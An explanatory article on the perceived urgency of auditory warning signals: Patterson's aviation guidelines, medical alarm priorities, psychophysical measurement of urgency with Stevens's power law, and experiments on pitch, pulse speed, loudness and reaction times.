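# Perceived urgency of warning signals and matching it to the hazard

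## What perceived urgency is and why it should match the hazard

Perceived urgency is how pressing a warning feels to the person who receives it. A warning's pitch, speed, loudness, wording or colour can change how urgent it feels regardless of the actual danger, so alarm designers try to match the urgency to the danger. Much of the work on how to do this goes back to guidelines that Roy Patterson, a hearing researcher at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, wrote for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in 1982.

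Some airliners of the time carried as many as sixteen auditory warnings and alerts. In *Guide lines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft*, Patterson judged most of them too loud, and a few so loud that the crew could not talk over them. On the Boeing 727, the strongest parts of the take-off and undercarriage horn reached about 105 decibels, up to 23 decibels above the maximum he recommended. In a survey of British Airways pilots, nobody rated any warning too soft. Each warning also had only one mode, full emergency, although most of those that sounded were false or came from normal flying, like the overspeed warning that goes off as an aircraft leaves level flight to descend. When the crew expected one of these warnings, a member might sit with "a finger poised over the cancel button".

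On the newer aircraft, some low-priority alerts also sounded more urgent than high-priority ones, which lowering the volume would not have fixed. The sounds for passenger evacuation and for selective call (a radio call to that one aircraft) pulsed faster than the sounds for problems that required immediate action, and fast pulses feel urgent. The horn for a wrongly configured aircraft had no rhythm and relied on an abrupt start and high volume. Manufacturers had added warnings one at a time over many years, making sure that each new sound differed from the old ones but apparently not that its urgency ranked correctly among them.

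### Hazard level and its three parts

Hazard level is how serious the real situation is. It depends on how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and how soon someone must act. Older papers use the term "situational urgency", which *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals* (Haas and Edworthy, 1995) defines as the urgency of the condition that a signal represents. The paper reports a "serious mismatch" in some environments between situational urgency and the urgency people hear. Urgency mapping is the attempt to remove this mismatch by designing warnings so that the ones that feel most urgent signal the highest hazard levels. *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings* (Hellier and Edworthy, 1999) describes this aim as well established.

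The severity of a hazard should be kept separate from how soon it causes harm, as medical emergencies show. A patient whose heart stops can die within minutes. A patient who stops breathing can also die, but usually later, because the body still holds some oxygen. The guidance on alarm priority in the international standard for medical alarms, *Subclause 6.1.2*, therefore lists a stopped heart as an "immediate" problem and most pauses in breathing as "prompt" ones, which cause no injury for at least several minutes. A failed pump for maintenance fluids is less urgent still, since it may take hours to hurt anyone.

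The guidance accounts for likelihood indirectly. Manufacturers should first weigh severity and speed of onset, and then how reliably the alarm condition identifies a real event in the patient or the equipment. If a sensor often reports a stopped heart because a lead has fallen off, its alarm is less likely to mean the heart has stopped than an alarm from a sensor that is rarely wrong. Patterson's crews knew this from experience because so many of their warnings were false.

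Someone then has to reduce these considerations to one alarm priority, the rank that shows people which alarm to handle first. Patterson and the medical guidance both rank alarms mainly by how quickly a person must respond. A grave but slow hazard may therefore get a mild signal, which a listener could mistake for a sign that the hazard is harmless. Ranking by response time still makes sense, because an alarm can prompt a person to act now or later but can convey little about the size of the harm. Where harm would arrive before anyone could respond, the medical guidance recommends an automatic safeguard. It also advises manufacturers to choose the lowest priority that their risk analysis allows, and to keep high priority for the few conditions that need a response within seconds or a couple of minutes.

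### Two kinds of mismatch

A warning that sounds too urgent can make a minor fault feel like an emergency. Patterson observed that a loud warning distracted the crew, who looked for the cancel button before they looked for the problem. A crew that silences a warning in order to talk may then forget it while they deal with something else. People who have learned that an alarm usually means nothing may remove it. *Encoding Urgency in Legacy Audio Alerting Systems* (Brock, Ballas and McFarlane, 2005) relays anecdotes from the United States Navy about operators who clipped the wires of a harsh buzzer that sounded until they acknowledged a message. The same buzzer announced every alert in that system, so cutting its wires would have silenced vital alerts as well as routine ones.

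Even for a serious hazard such as an aircraft stall, a warning can be so urgent that it hinders the response. *Auditory warning sounds in the work environment* (Patterson, 1990) quotes a confidential report by a pilot whose small airliner, a Jetstream, gave a stall warning at night with a loud sound, a shaking control column and several lights. The pilot was "frightened numb for several seconds" and tried to work out how to cancel the noise when the recovery should have been instinctive.

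The opposite error is a signal that makes an emergency feel minor, which can be expected to delay or prevent a response. Patterson's example is a passenger helicopter that descended into the sea while its pilots searched for land in fog. They did not see a flashing yellow light behind the control column, which showed that they were dangerously low. The accident report concluded that a warning sound would almost certainly have prevented the crash. This is imperfect evidence about urgency, because the pilots never saw the light and so could not misjudge how urgent it was. But it shows how a signal too weak for its hazard fails, and it was part of the argument for adding warning sounds to helicopters, which until then had none.

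Both errors can occur at once when several alarms sound together, because people judge urgency partly by comparison. If the sound for a call from the ground seems more urgent than the sound for a failing engine, the crew may attend to them in the wrong order, even though each sound would have worked on its own. Patterson wanted the character of the sound to make its priority obvious without further thought, which matters most to people who are already busy. In 1982 he based his case on surveys, pilots' accounts and what was known about hearing. The case was sensible, but he had no experiment showing that crews performed better with well-matched warnings than with badly matched ones.

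### Pulses, bursts and a warning that escalates

Patterson's solution was to build every warning from small parts. The smallest is the pulse, a single short sound. He recommended pulses of 0.1 to 0.15 seconds for aircraft, and later designers have used pulses of up to about 0.3 seconds. Each pulse rises to full strength over 20 to 30 milliseconds, which is fast enough to get attention but slow enough not to startle. It contains a set of harmonics, which are tones at whole-number multiples of one low frequency. This frequency, called the fundamental, largely sets the pitch we hear.

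Several pulses in a rhythm make a burst, which lasts one or two seconds and sounds somewhat like a short piece of a tune. A complete warning consists of bursts, silences and often a spoken message. Patterson wanted its main components to be 15 to 25 decibels above the faintest level that a listener could detect in the cabin noise, and wrote that a sound 15 decibels above that level is difficult to miss. He advised gaps between pulses of less than 150 milliseconds for urgent warnings and more than 300 for others. Many later studies instead give the inter-onset interval, which is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next. A pulse of 100 milliseconds followed by a gap of 150 has an inter-onset interval of 250. Pulses come faster when the interval is shorter.

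This construction lets a designer change how urgent a warning feels without turning it into a different warning. Patterson's example signalled an unsafe undercarriage with a burst of six pulses, four close together and then two at irregular intervals. The rhythm and the waveform inside the pulse identified the warning and stayed the same, while the gaps and the loudness could change.

When the fault occurs, the burst plays twice at a moderate level, with gaps of 50 milliseconds between the first four pulses. A voice then names the problem. After that, the pulses spread out and the level falls until a person speaking loudly can talk over the warning. If the fault persists for a reasonable time, the warning plays at the highest level Patterson allowed, with no gaps between the clustered pulses, and then returns to its quieter, more spread-out form. A cycle takes 32 seconds, and sound fills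 less than a quarter of it. Patterson had not yet tried the prototype on a flight deck when he described it.

He meant this pattern for the highest of three priority levels, which he took from an airline industry document on future warning systems. Emergencies require immediate action, and each of the four to six would have its own sound followed by a key word. Abnormal conditions require the crew's immediate awareness. The ten or so conditions at this level would share one attention-getting sound, and a spoken phrase would identify the condition. Advisories would have a soft sound and no speech, to prompt the crew to check the displays when convenient. Using fewer sounds also meant less to memorise. When Patterson and a colleague taught novices ten aircraft warnings, the novices learned the first four to six quickly, but each further one took about five more minutes.

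The escalation is based on elapsed time, which does not show whether the crew have missed a fault or are already working on it. To address this, Patterson suggested a panel on which the crew could indicate what they thought the problem was. A correct answer would keep the warning in the background for longer, and a wrong one would trigger the most urgent version at once. His 1990 account describes a simpler mechanism, in which only the quiet version continues, as a reminder, once someone acknowledges the warning.

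How fast a warning should escalate also depends on the vehicle. Large airliners cannot change configuration quickly, and their pilots learn not to react instantly. Helicopter pilots often have less time. Lower, Wheeler and colleagues, including Patterson, therefore changed the sequence for the Royal Navy's Sea King in *The Design and Production of Auditory Warnings for Helicopters* (1986). If the pilot does not react to the first burst of a priority 1 warning, the urgent version follows directly. Warnings of priority 2 and 3 first switch to the background version for some seconds, to avoid bothering a busy pilot. The first bursts also differ in urgency, with priority 1 the most urgent.

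The plan, written for aircraft, also influenced medical alarms. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* (2023) traces the design guidance in the early medical alarm standard to Patterson's work. The 2020 amendment to that standard still has three grades of urgency, which *Re-Sounding Alarms* describes as one note for low, three for medium and ten for high.

### Measuring how urgent a sound feels

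Patterson told designers in which direction to adjust a warning's sound, but not by how much. He thought they would have to find the exact gaps by trial for each new warning. Doing better requires a way to measure perceived urgency.

The simplest method is ranking, in which listeners put sounds in order from most to least urgent. In *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, Hellier and Edworthy (1989) played listeners three bursts at a time and asked them to pick the most urgent, then the next most urgent. Seven bursts form 21 pairs, and ranking three bursts compares three pairs, so seven well-chosen trios are enough to compare every burst with every other. The method also shows when a listener's answers are inconsistent, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. If many listeners do this, the sounds probably do not differ clearly in urgency.

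Ranking sounds by urgency shows their order but not how far apart they are. The top two might be nearly alike and the third much less urgent, and they would still be ranked one, two and three. Magnitude estimation measures these differences by asking listeners to give each sound a number in proportion to how urgent it feels, so a sound that feels twice as urgent gets twice the number. Hellier and Edworthy told their listeners to use 100 for the most urgent sound imaginable and 0 for the least, and to preserve the ratios in between. The upper limit can conflict with the ratios, because a listener who has given an early sound 70 has no number left for one that feels twice as urgent.

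Other versions avoid this. In free-modulus estimation, listeners choose their own range of numbers. In fixed-modulus estimation, the experimenter assigns a number to a reference sound. In *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, Hellier (1991) compared both with category estimation, where listeners sort sounds into set categories, and cross-modality matching, where they show how urgent a sound seems through another sense, for instance by drawing a longer line for a more urgent sound. She recommended free-modulus estimation or cross-modality matching.

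Once each sound has a number, a researcher can ask how the feeling grows as the sound changes. The usual answer is a formula that the psychologist S. S. Stevens put forward in 1957:

S = kO^m

Here S is the strength of the feeling, in this case perceived urgency, and O is a physical quantity such as the number of pulses per second. The constant k adjusts for the units and for the size of the numbers that listeners use. The exponent m determines how steeply urgency grows with O. If m is 1, doubling O doubles the urgency. If m is 0.5, doubling O raises urgency by only about 41 per cent, and O must quadruple to double urgency. If m is 2, doubling O makes the sound four times as urgent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log S = log k + m log O, which is a straight line with slope m. Researchers therefore find the exponent by plotting log S against log O and measuring the slope.

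The formula also gives the physical change needed to produce a desired change in urgency. To make a warning feel 1.5 times as urgent, a designer must multiply O by 1.5^(1/m), which is 1.5 if m is 1 and 2.25 if m is 0.5. A larger exponent therefore means that a smaller physical change is enough. The best quantity to use also depends on how far it can be varied. A quantity with an exponent of 0.5 can quadruple urgency if it can be increased sixteenfold, while one with an exponent of 1 can only double urgency if the hardware allows no more than a doubling of O.

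Even a perfect exponent would describe only the urgency of the sounds. Listeners can rate sounds on a numerical scale of urgency, but no comparable experiment gives a number for an engine fire or an empty fluid bag, so designers can only match the order of the sounds to the order of the hazards. Lower and colleagues asked only for this in the Sea King, where they wanted the warnings "coarsely graded for priority".

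## How pitch, speed and repetition make a sound urgent

To grade warnings even coarsely, a designer has to know which changes make a sound feel more urgent and how big they must be. Judy Edworthy, who had worked on the Sea King warnings, and Elizabeth Hellier, her colleague in Plymouth, England, spent about ten years measuring this. They kept Patterson's pulses and bursts, changed a few properties at a time and asked people how urgent the sounds felt.

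### Twelve listeners and three equations

In 1989 Hellier and Edworthy measured how urgency changes with how often a pattern repeats, how fast the pulses come and how long the burst lasts. All the bursts were equally loud and used the same pulse, which was 200 milliseconds long with a fundamental of 300 hertz and 15 harmonics. The listeners, twelve psychology undergraduates, heard seven bursts in each experiment. They first ranked the bursts in groups of three, then rated them from 0 to 100.

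In the repetition experiment, each burst contained one to six pairs of pulses, each with one pulse at 300 hertz and one at 200, and there was almost no gap between pulses. In the speed experiment, all pulses were at 300 hertz, and the silence between them ranged from 950 milliseconds down to 9 while the length of the burst stayed about the same. In the length experiment, pitch and speed stayed fixed, and bursts ranged from two pulses (0.4 seconds) to twelve (about 2.5 seconds).

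The average rankings came out in the predicted order. Bursts with more repetitions, faster pulses or greater length felt more urgent. On a scale where 1 means completely consistent ranking, the listeners scored between 0.84 and 0.89. Hellier and Edworthy then fitted Stevens's law to the average ratings and got three equations:

urgency = 22.13 × (number of repetitions)^0.69

urgency = 18.32 × (2500 / time between pulses)^0.61

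urgency = 1.65 × (length of burst)^0.49

Times are in milliseconds. The "time between pulses" must mean the inter-onset interval, although the paper describes it as the gap. With only the silent gap, the equation would give the fastest burst a rating of nearly 570 on a scale that stops at 100. Inter-onset intervals give plausible ratings of 83 for the fastest burst and 29 for the slowest.

According to these equations, doubling the number of repetitions raises urgency by 61 per cent, doubling the speed by 53 per cent and doubling the length by 40 per cent. Each equation accounted for at least 99 per cent of the variation in the seven averages it was fitted to, but averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Hellier and Edworthy concluded that repetition and speed affected urgency more than length did.

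The comparison between repetition and length is less reliable than the equations suggest. In both experiments the bursts ran from two pulses to twelve at a fixed speed, and the only real difference was that the pitch alternated in one set and stayed level in the other. Hellier and Edworthy acknowledged that nobody can separate repetition from length if the speed is constant. The gap between 0.69 and 0.49 must therefore come from the alternating pitch or from chance, which is possible because only twelve people took part and they heard the two sets two weeks apart.

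Speed has a similar complication, because the faster bursts in that experiment also had more pulses and more sound overall. All the bursts lasted about the same time, so the slowest contained three pulses and the fastest contained twelve.

A fourth experiment increased repetition and speed together while keeping the length the same, and it produced the most consistent rankings, at 0.94. This is probably the most useful result for a designer, because a warning can become much more urgent without taking longer, which matters in a cockpit where people also need to talk.

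### The other ingredients of an urgent sound

Timing is only part of what makes a sound urgent. In *Improving auditory warning design*, Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) tested a wider range of properties, both within each pulse and in how pulses form a burst. As in 1989, listeners ranked the sounds and then rated them from 0 to 100.

Within a pulse, a higher fundamental frequency made the sound more urgent. Irregular harmonics, which are tones that do not fall at whole-number multiples of the fundamental, also increased urgency and made the pulse sound rougher and less musical. The shape of the pulse, meaning how quickly it rises to full strength and dies away, affected urgency as well. Delayed harmonics, which enter after the pulse has started, also had a consistent effect.

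For bursts, the clearest list with actual values is in Campbell, Richard and colleagues (2007), in *Crash Warning System Interfaces*, a set of guidelines for car warnings that covers much the same properties:

| Property | More urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 pulses a second | 1.5 pulses a second |
| Change of speed | speeds up | slows down |
| Rhythm | evenly spaced pulses | unevenly spaced pulses |
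| Repetition | four groups of four pulses | one group of four pulses |
| Fundamental frequency | 800 hertz | 200 hertz |
| Range of pitch | 9 semitones | 3 semitones |
| Pattern of pitch | random | moves down or up |
| Melody | atonal | resolves, like the end of a tune |

Most of these effects are intuitive, but the effect of rhythm is surprising. Irregular harmonics and a random melody raise urgency, while an irregular rhythm lowers it slightly. Suied, Susini and McAdams (2008), in *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times*, point out that the irregular rhythm in the 1991 experiments was syncopated, meaning the pulses fell off the beat but listeners could still hear a beat. A truly unpredictable rhythm might well have a different effect.

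After finding the direction of each effect, Edworthy and her colleagues combined the effects in 13 new warnings and predicted how listeners would rank them by urgency. The listeners' ranking closely matched the prediction. This was a better test than the earlier experiments because a designer has to choose pitch, speed and rhythm together, and effects measured separately could have cancelled or distorted each other when combined.

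Guillaume, Drake and colleagues, a French group, repeated this test by a different method in *Perception of Urgency and Alarm Design*. They also made 13 sequences on Edworthy's principles. The sequence meant to be most urgent had an inter-onset interval of 150 milliseconds, an average pitch of 600 hertz, random harmonics, a random melody and pulses that reached full strength in 20 milliseconds. The one meant to be least urgent had an interval of 550 milliseconds that lengthened during the sequence, a falling pitch averaging 290 hertz, regular harmonics and pulses that took 180 milliseconds to reach full strength.

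One group of listeners, told nothing about urgency, judged only how different the sounds in each pair were. Another group also judged which was more urgent. Guillaume and colleagues turned each set of judgements into a map that places sounds close together if people treat them as similar. The main dimensions of the two maps closely matched, with a correlation of 0.948, so people judging urgency seemed to respond to the same audible properties as people judging only difference. Predicted and judged urgency had a correlation of 0.94.

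That strongly confirms that the properties create urgency in combination, but it gives a designer less information about each one, because nearly all of them change together in a set like this. The fast sequences are also high, harsh and abrupt. In the statistical analysis, the properties that mattered were pitch range, pulse shape, the regularity of the harmonics and speed. Later research for NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, produced an overlapping list for collision warnings: frequency, harmonics, pulse duration, the interval between bursts and the proportion of time that a sound spends at its peak.

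### Building equal steps of urgency

Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) measured the size of such effects in a second paper, *Improving auditory warning design*, by fitting Stevens's law to speed, fundamental frequency, repetition and inharmonicity, which is how far the harmonics depart from their regular positions.

Brock and colleagues report exponents of 1.35 for speed and 0.502 for repetition, both larger than those for pitch and inharmonicity. Speed was the only property with an exponent above 1, which means that urgency grew faster than speed itself. For pitch, Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a non-monotonic function of pulse rate*, quote an exponent of 0.37 from Hellier and Edworthy's 1999 paper.

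Hellier and her colleagues then tried to use the exponents to work out which changes in pitch, speed and repetition are equivalent. If a certain rise in pitch and a certain rise in speed each make a sound 30 per cent more urgent, a designer should be able to use either one. The researchers gave speed, repetition and pitch three levels each (low, medium and high), with each level 30 per cent more urgent than the one below, which made 27 bursts in all.

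The predicted urgency of a burst is the sum of its scores for speed, repetition and pitch, with low counted as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2. A burst with high speed, high repetition and low pitch scores 4, as does one with high speed, medium repetition and medium pitch, so the two should feel equally urgent. The 27 bursts should fall into seven groups, with scores from 0 to 6.

The predicted and actual orders of urgency were highly correlated. But raising the pitch from low to high changed the urgency much more than raising the speed or the repetition did, although the steps were predicted to be equal.

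The size of the change each property needs may explain this. To get 30 per cent more urgency with an exponent of 1.35, the pulses need to come only about 21 per cent faster. With an exponent of 0.502, the burst needs about 69 per cent more repetitions. With an exponent of 0.37, the pitch has to double, rising a full octave. Two such steps raise the pitch by two octaves, an obvious change, but raise the speed by less than half. Hellier and colleagues offered a similar account as one possible explanation, suggesting that a step in one property may use up a larger share of its usable range than a step in another. They also suggested that the properties may be different in kind, so that a change in one could not be matched exactly to a change in another.

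A designer in their own workshop could therefore use the exponents to rank combined warnings in about the right order of urgency, but using them to make two quite different sounds equally urgent would be riskier.

### What it takes to double the urgency

Suppose a warning has two pulses a second and a fundamental of 300 hertz, and a designer wants a version that feels twice as urgent. Under Stevens's law, the designer has to multiply either the pulse rate or the fundamental by 2^(1/m), where m is the exponent for that quantity.

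To double perceived urgency through speed, a warning must be about 1.67 times as fast (2^(1/1.35)). The inter-onset interval falls from 500 milliseconds to 300, or about 3.3 pulses a second. To do the same through pitch, the fundamental must be about 6.5 times as high (2^(1/0.37)), rising from 300 hertz to about 1,950, nearly three octaves. Repetition has an exponent of 0.502, so doubling urgency takes about four times as many repetitions.

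Suied and colleagues describe speed as the most efficient way to communicate urgency, but a designer can increase it only so far. If the pulses last 200 milliseconds and already start every 300, the designer can speed them up only by half before they run into each other. That would make the warning about 73 per cent more urgent, short of the doubling. Shorter pulses would leave more room, but they would change the character of the sound, and the crew might no longer recognise it.

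A designer can also combine smaller changes in speed and pitch. Pulses that come 40 per cent faster make a warning about 1.58 times as urgent, and raising the pitch by one octave makes it about 1.29 times as urgent. If these effects multiply, the two changes together slightly more than double the urgency. The real increase might be larger, because pitch had more influence than expected when Hellier and colleagues combined it with other properties.

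### Why the speed exponent changed

The worked example depends on an exponent of 1.35 for speed, but the same laboratory had found 0.61 in 1989. If 0.61 is correct, the pulses must be more than three times as fast to double the urgency. A designer who trusted the later figure would increase the speed by only 67 per cent, and the warning would feel about 37 per cent more urgent.

The most likely cause is the 1989 rating scale, which ran from 0 to 100. Few people would rate a harsh, buzzing burst near 0, even a slow one, and nobody could rate one above 100. The inter-onset interval of the slowest burst was 5.5 times as long as that of the fastest. With an exponent of 1.35, the fastest burst should have felt ten times as urgent as the slowest, which would have required ratings of about 83 and 8. The 1989 equation gives 83 and 29, perhaps because listeners were reluctant to use the bottom of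 the scale.

The later exponents probably came from one of the methods without a fixed upper limit that Hellier recommended in her 1991 thesis, which covered the same four properties as the 1993 paper. Russo and Jones provide some independent support. Their listeners rated pulses of noise using numbers of their own choosing, which gave an exponent of 1.10. The ratio of the fastest speed to the slowest was about the same as in 1989. Their sounds were different and generally faster, so the comparison is loose, but 1.10 is much closer to 1.35 than to 0.61.

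The scale cannot explain everything. If it compressed the ratings for speed, it should have compressed those for repetition too, but the exponent for repetition fell from 0.69 in 1989 to 0.502 in 1993, while the exponent for speed rose. The alternating pitch may have inflated the 1989 value for repetition, since the otherwise similar experiment on length gave 0.49. Listeners may also tend to spread their numbers over whatever range of sounds they hear. In all three of the 1989 experiments, the fitted ratings start between 22 and 31 and end at about 80. If listeners use much the same span of numbers each time, a narrow range of sounds will give a steep slope and a wide range a shallow one.

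The figure of 1.35 describes how a group of people rated certain sounds by a certain method, and shouldn't be treated as a constant of human hearing. There is very good evidence that faster pulses feel more urgent, but a manufacturer should test how much more urgent they feel with its own sounds and listeners before relying on the figure.

### Adding loudness

Most of these experiments kept loudness constant because, as Guillaume and colleagues note, it affects urgency so strongly that it could mask the effects of everything else. They also note that designers can make little use of loudness. In a noisy workplace, a quiet alarm goes unheard and a very loud one is painful, so the usable range is narrow.

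Haas and Edworthy combined three fundamental frequencies (200, 500 and 800 hertz), three speeds, set by the gap between pulses (0, 300 and 500 milliseconds), and three sound levels (5, 25 and 40 decibels above the background of a quiet test chamber). This gave 27 signals, each a train of four repetitions, which listeners rated by magnitude estimation, using numbers of their own choosing. Because every pitch occurred with every speed and level, the design could separate the effects of features that usually vary together in real alarms.

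In *Designing urgency into auditory warnings using pitch, speed and loudness*, Haas and Edworthy (1996) found that higher pitch, faster pulses and greater loudness each raised urgency ratings. Signals that combined all three felt the most urgent and got the quickest responses. But when Haas and Edworthy looked at each property separately, they reported faster responses only for higher pitch and greater loudness.

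Part of the reason may be that people can hear a sound's pitch and loudness from the start but cannot tell how fast its rhythm is until the second pulse arrives. By then they may already be pressing the button. Suied and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result in another experiment, where each pulse lasted 350 milliseconds and people responded after about 450.

The range of sound levels in this study was far wider than most workplaces would allow or than the 10-decibel band Patterson recommended. A signal 5 decibels above the background may be hard to notice, and one 40 decibels above it would be the kind of alarm he was trying to get rid of. Loudness therefore contributes less to a well-designed set of warnings than its effect in the laboratory suggests. Haas and Edworthy hoped to turn their results into a mathematical model that designers could use to choose a level of urgency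 and calculate a sound to match.

### When pulses fuse into a tone

Speeding up a warning's pulses may not keep making it more urgent, because listeners stop hearing very rapid pulses as separate sounds. At about 35 a second, the pulses begin to merge into a continuous tone, and listeners hear any further increase in rate as a rise in pitch.

Russo and Jones used this to ask why a fast or high sound seems urgent. Rate alone might matter, whether people hear it as speed or as pitch. Or listeners may have learned to treat both speed and high pitch as signs of alarm, because people speak faster and at a higher pitch when they are agitated. In either case, urgency might rise smoothly from slow pulses to high tones. But if people respond to speed and pitch as separate sensations, urgency could drop at rates where neither is clear.

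Thirty listeners rated how urgent 13 trains of white-noise pulses felt. Each train lasted 2.5 seconds, and the rates ranged from about 3 pulses a second to 200. In every train, noise alternated with equal amounts of silence, so faster trains did not contain more sound. This removes one of the complications in the 1989 speed experiment.

Urgency rose with speed up to 17.7 pulses a second, fell as the pulses began to blur, and then rose again once they had become a tone, reaching a second high point at 200 a second. That was the fastest rate tested, so the ratings might have kept rising at higher rates. A single power law cannot describe a curve that changes direction twice, so Russo and Jones fitted one to each rising part. The exponent was 1.10 up to 17.7 pulses a second and 0.32 from 35 to 200. These are close to the exponents Hellier and Edworthy had reported using different sounds, which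 were 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch.

Russo and Jones asked another 27 people how strongly each train gave them a sense of pitch, to check that the dip was where speed gives way to pitch. Between 17.7 and 35 pulses a second, the sense of pitch was no stronger than for plain noise. Above 35 it rose sharply. Urgency therefore fell where the pulses were too fast to hear separately but too slow to hear as a note, which supports the view that people respond to speed and pitch themselves.

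In a last experiment, nine people used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a circle while simulated forces pushed it about, and pressed a button as soon as they heard a pulse train. They took about 385 milliseconds to respond at the first peak and about the same at 200 pulses a second. They took 524 and 546 milliseconds for the two slowest trains, and 483 at 50 pulses a second, just after the dip. Across the 13 trains, the correlation between average urgency and average response time was −0.84, so people generally responded faster to the sounds that another group had rated as more urgent. The group was small, and pressing a button is much simpler than dealing with an engine fire. But these people had not been rating anything, so it is harder to dismiss the dip as a quirk of how people use numbers.

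Most warnings pulse much more slowly than the rate at the peak. At 17.7 pulses a second, a new pulse starts every 57 milliseconds, but Patterson's shortest pulses last 100 milliseconds, so a designer who follows his method will stay on the first rising part of the curve. The dip is more of a risk with simple electronic buzzers, which can switch on and off very quickly, because someone might increase the rate expecting more urgency and get less.

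Researchers have not settled why faster sounds feel more urgent. Hellier investigated whether changes in how long a sound seems to last might be part of the reason. Faster bursts seemed longer to her listeners, which fits the finding that longer bursts feel more urgent. But melodies seemed shorter as they sounded more unresolved, even though this also makes them feel more urgent. She concluded that apparent duration plays some part, and that its role may depend on which property of the sound is changing.

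### Sounds that people already know

All these experiments used sounds that meant nothing to listeners. Real alarms acquire meanings, which can override the effect of their acoustics. After confirming Edworthy's findings with artificial sequences, Guillaume and colleagues repeated their study with 35 alarms from military aircraft. The judgements of urgency and of difference no longer matched well, and the correlation between the main dimensions of the two maps fell from 0.948 to 0.56. Some alarms sounded much alike but differed greatly in perceived urgency. Guillaume and colleagues think listeners recognised certain sounds and judged the danger they associated with them.

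Brock and colleagues designed new alerts for the United States Navy but had to keep its existing harsh buzzer. The hardware could only switch the buzzer on and off, so they relied on timing. They designed five bursts and predicted their order of urgency from the exponents 1.35 and 0.502, with an allowance for rhythm. Ten listeners' average ratings followed exactly that order, from 82.5 down to 51.2, which is a good result given that the exponents came from quite different sounds.

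However, one of the slower bursts, made up of two long buzzes, divided the listeners. The calculation ranked it fourth, but some people thought it the most urgent. Brock and colleagues realised that it resembled someone pressing an office intercom twice to demand attention. They left it out of the final set because a sound that is urgent to some people and mild to others is no use for showing priority.

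Sailors were also less impressed than the listeners in the laboratory. Twenty people with operational experience tried the new system, which used shorter versions of three of the bursts, and rated 29 of its features for usefulness. The graded sounds came last, with 3.85 out of 7, while a simple beep to remind them of unanswered messages scored 5.31. Some sailors said they might have appreciated the graded sounds with more practice, so the low score may reflect unfamiliarity more than a fault in the sounds. The evaluation did not test whether the graded sounds improved anyone's performance.

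Even with unfamiliar sounds, an average can hide listeners who respond in the opposite way to the majority. *Relation between perceived urgency of alarm signals and psychoacoustic parameters* describes a test in which 45 people judged the urgency of sounds that varied in roughness and in sharpness, the piercing quality of a sound with a lot of high-frequency energy. Roughness made no difference. About 70 per cent of the listeners found sharper sounds clearly more urgent, but the rest found them somewhat less urgent. Speed and repetition seem less likely to divide listeners this way, because the twelve students in the 1989 study ranked them too consistently for a minority of that size to be likely.

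## Whether urgent sounds get faster and better responses

Designers care about urgency ratings because they expect people to respond sooner and more sensibly to warnings that feel urgent. Russo and Jones found some support for this when people pressed a button faster for pulse trains that others had rated as more urgent, but other experiments have given mixed results. To respond well, a person also has to know what the alarm means and believe it.

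### Response times during another task

In 1995, Burt, Bartolome and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center tested whether the most urgent sound would get the fastest response (*A psychophysiological evaluation of the perceived urgency of auditory warning signals*). Participants heard three warning sounds, which differed in fundamental frequency and harmonics, during a tracking task that they did by hand in some periods and left to the computer in others. They could rank the sounds by urgency, but according to Suied and colleagues, their response times did not differ significantly between urgency levels. Tracking by hand did slow their responses.

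The sounds that felt most urgent in this experiment did not get a measurably faster response. Later researchers have interpreted the experiment in opposite ways. Guillaume and colleagues cite it as evidence that people under a heavy workload are much worse at perceiving urgency in a sound, while Suied and colleagues cite it as evidence that Edworthy's design rules still hold under such a workload.

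Loudness has a clearer effect. *The perceived urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, reports the experiment that Haas and Casali published in 1995. People listened for warnings in steady machinery noise while doing another task. The warnings came at 65 or 79 decibels, with gaps of 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds between pulses. Each pulse contained several tones in sequence, several tones at once, or a rising sweep.

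People responded faster to sounds they rated as more urgent, but the relationship was small. They rated louder pulses as more urgent and responded to them faster. They rated pulses made of tones in sequence as less urgent than the other kinds and took longer to detect them. Shorter gaps between pulses made a warning feel more urgent but didn't speed up responses, probably because people were already responding by the time they could hear the rhythm.

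Haas and Casali suggested that people respond faster to urgent sounds because these seem more important. Suied and colleagues reject this because shorter gaps raised urgency but did not speed up responses. Their objection is weak, since a gap that people have not yet heard cannot make a sound seem important. A better reason for doubt, which Suied and colleagues also note, is that people respond faster to louder sounds in general, and equally fast to equally loud sounds whatever the frequency. Loud warnings may therefore get quick responses because they are easier to detect.

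This would also explain why changes in pitch and harmonics made no clear difference at Langley. In 1996, Haas and Edworthy did find faster responses to higher-pitched signals, but those signals may also have seemed louder, because the ear is less sensitive at 200 hertz than at 800.

Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues (2000), in *The Relationship between Task Performance, Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency*, had people do a tracking task and respond to warnings already known to be high, medium or low in urgency. People responded faster to the high-urgency warning than to the other two. If the warnings differed in several properties at once, as sets of warnings usually do, any one of those properties could have produced the effect.

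### A gap of ten milliseconds

Suied and colleagues, funded by the carmaker Renault, tried to isolate the effect of pulse rate. Each pulse lasted only 20 milliseconds, so that listeners could hear the rhythm early. In one sound a new pulse started every 100 milliseconds, and in the other every 300. Thirteen people either kept a mouse pointer on a moving target with their weaker hand or watched the computer do it, and pressed the space bar whenever they heard a sound. Each person gave 300 responses before the experimenters mentioned urgency or asked for ratings.

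On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the fast sound 0.7 for urgency and the slow one 0.2, but they responded only about 10 milliseconds sooner to the fast sound. Average response times were 396 milliseconds for the fast sound and 406 for the slow one when people were tracking a target, and 297 and 307 when they only watched. A car at motorway speed, about 30 metres per second, travels 30 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. Tracking the target delayed responses by about 100 milliseconds, ten times as much as hearing the slower sound.

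Closely spaced pulses also sound slightly louder, which could have caused the faster responses. To test this, Suied and colleagues had separate listeners match the two sounds for loudness, then played the fast sound 5.4 decibels lower to a second group of thirteen people. This group still responded to the fast sound sooner than to the slow one, by 9 milliseconds while tracking and 6 milliseconds while watching.

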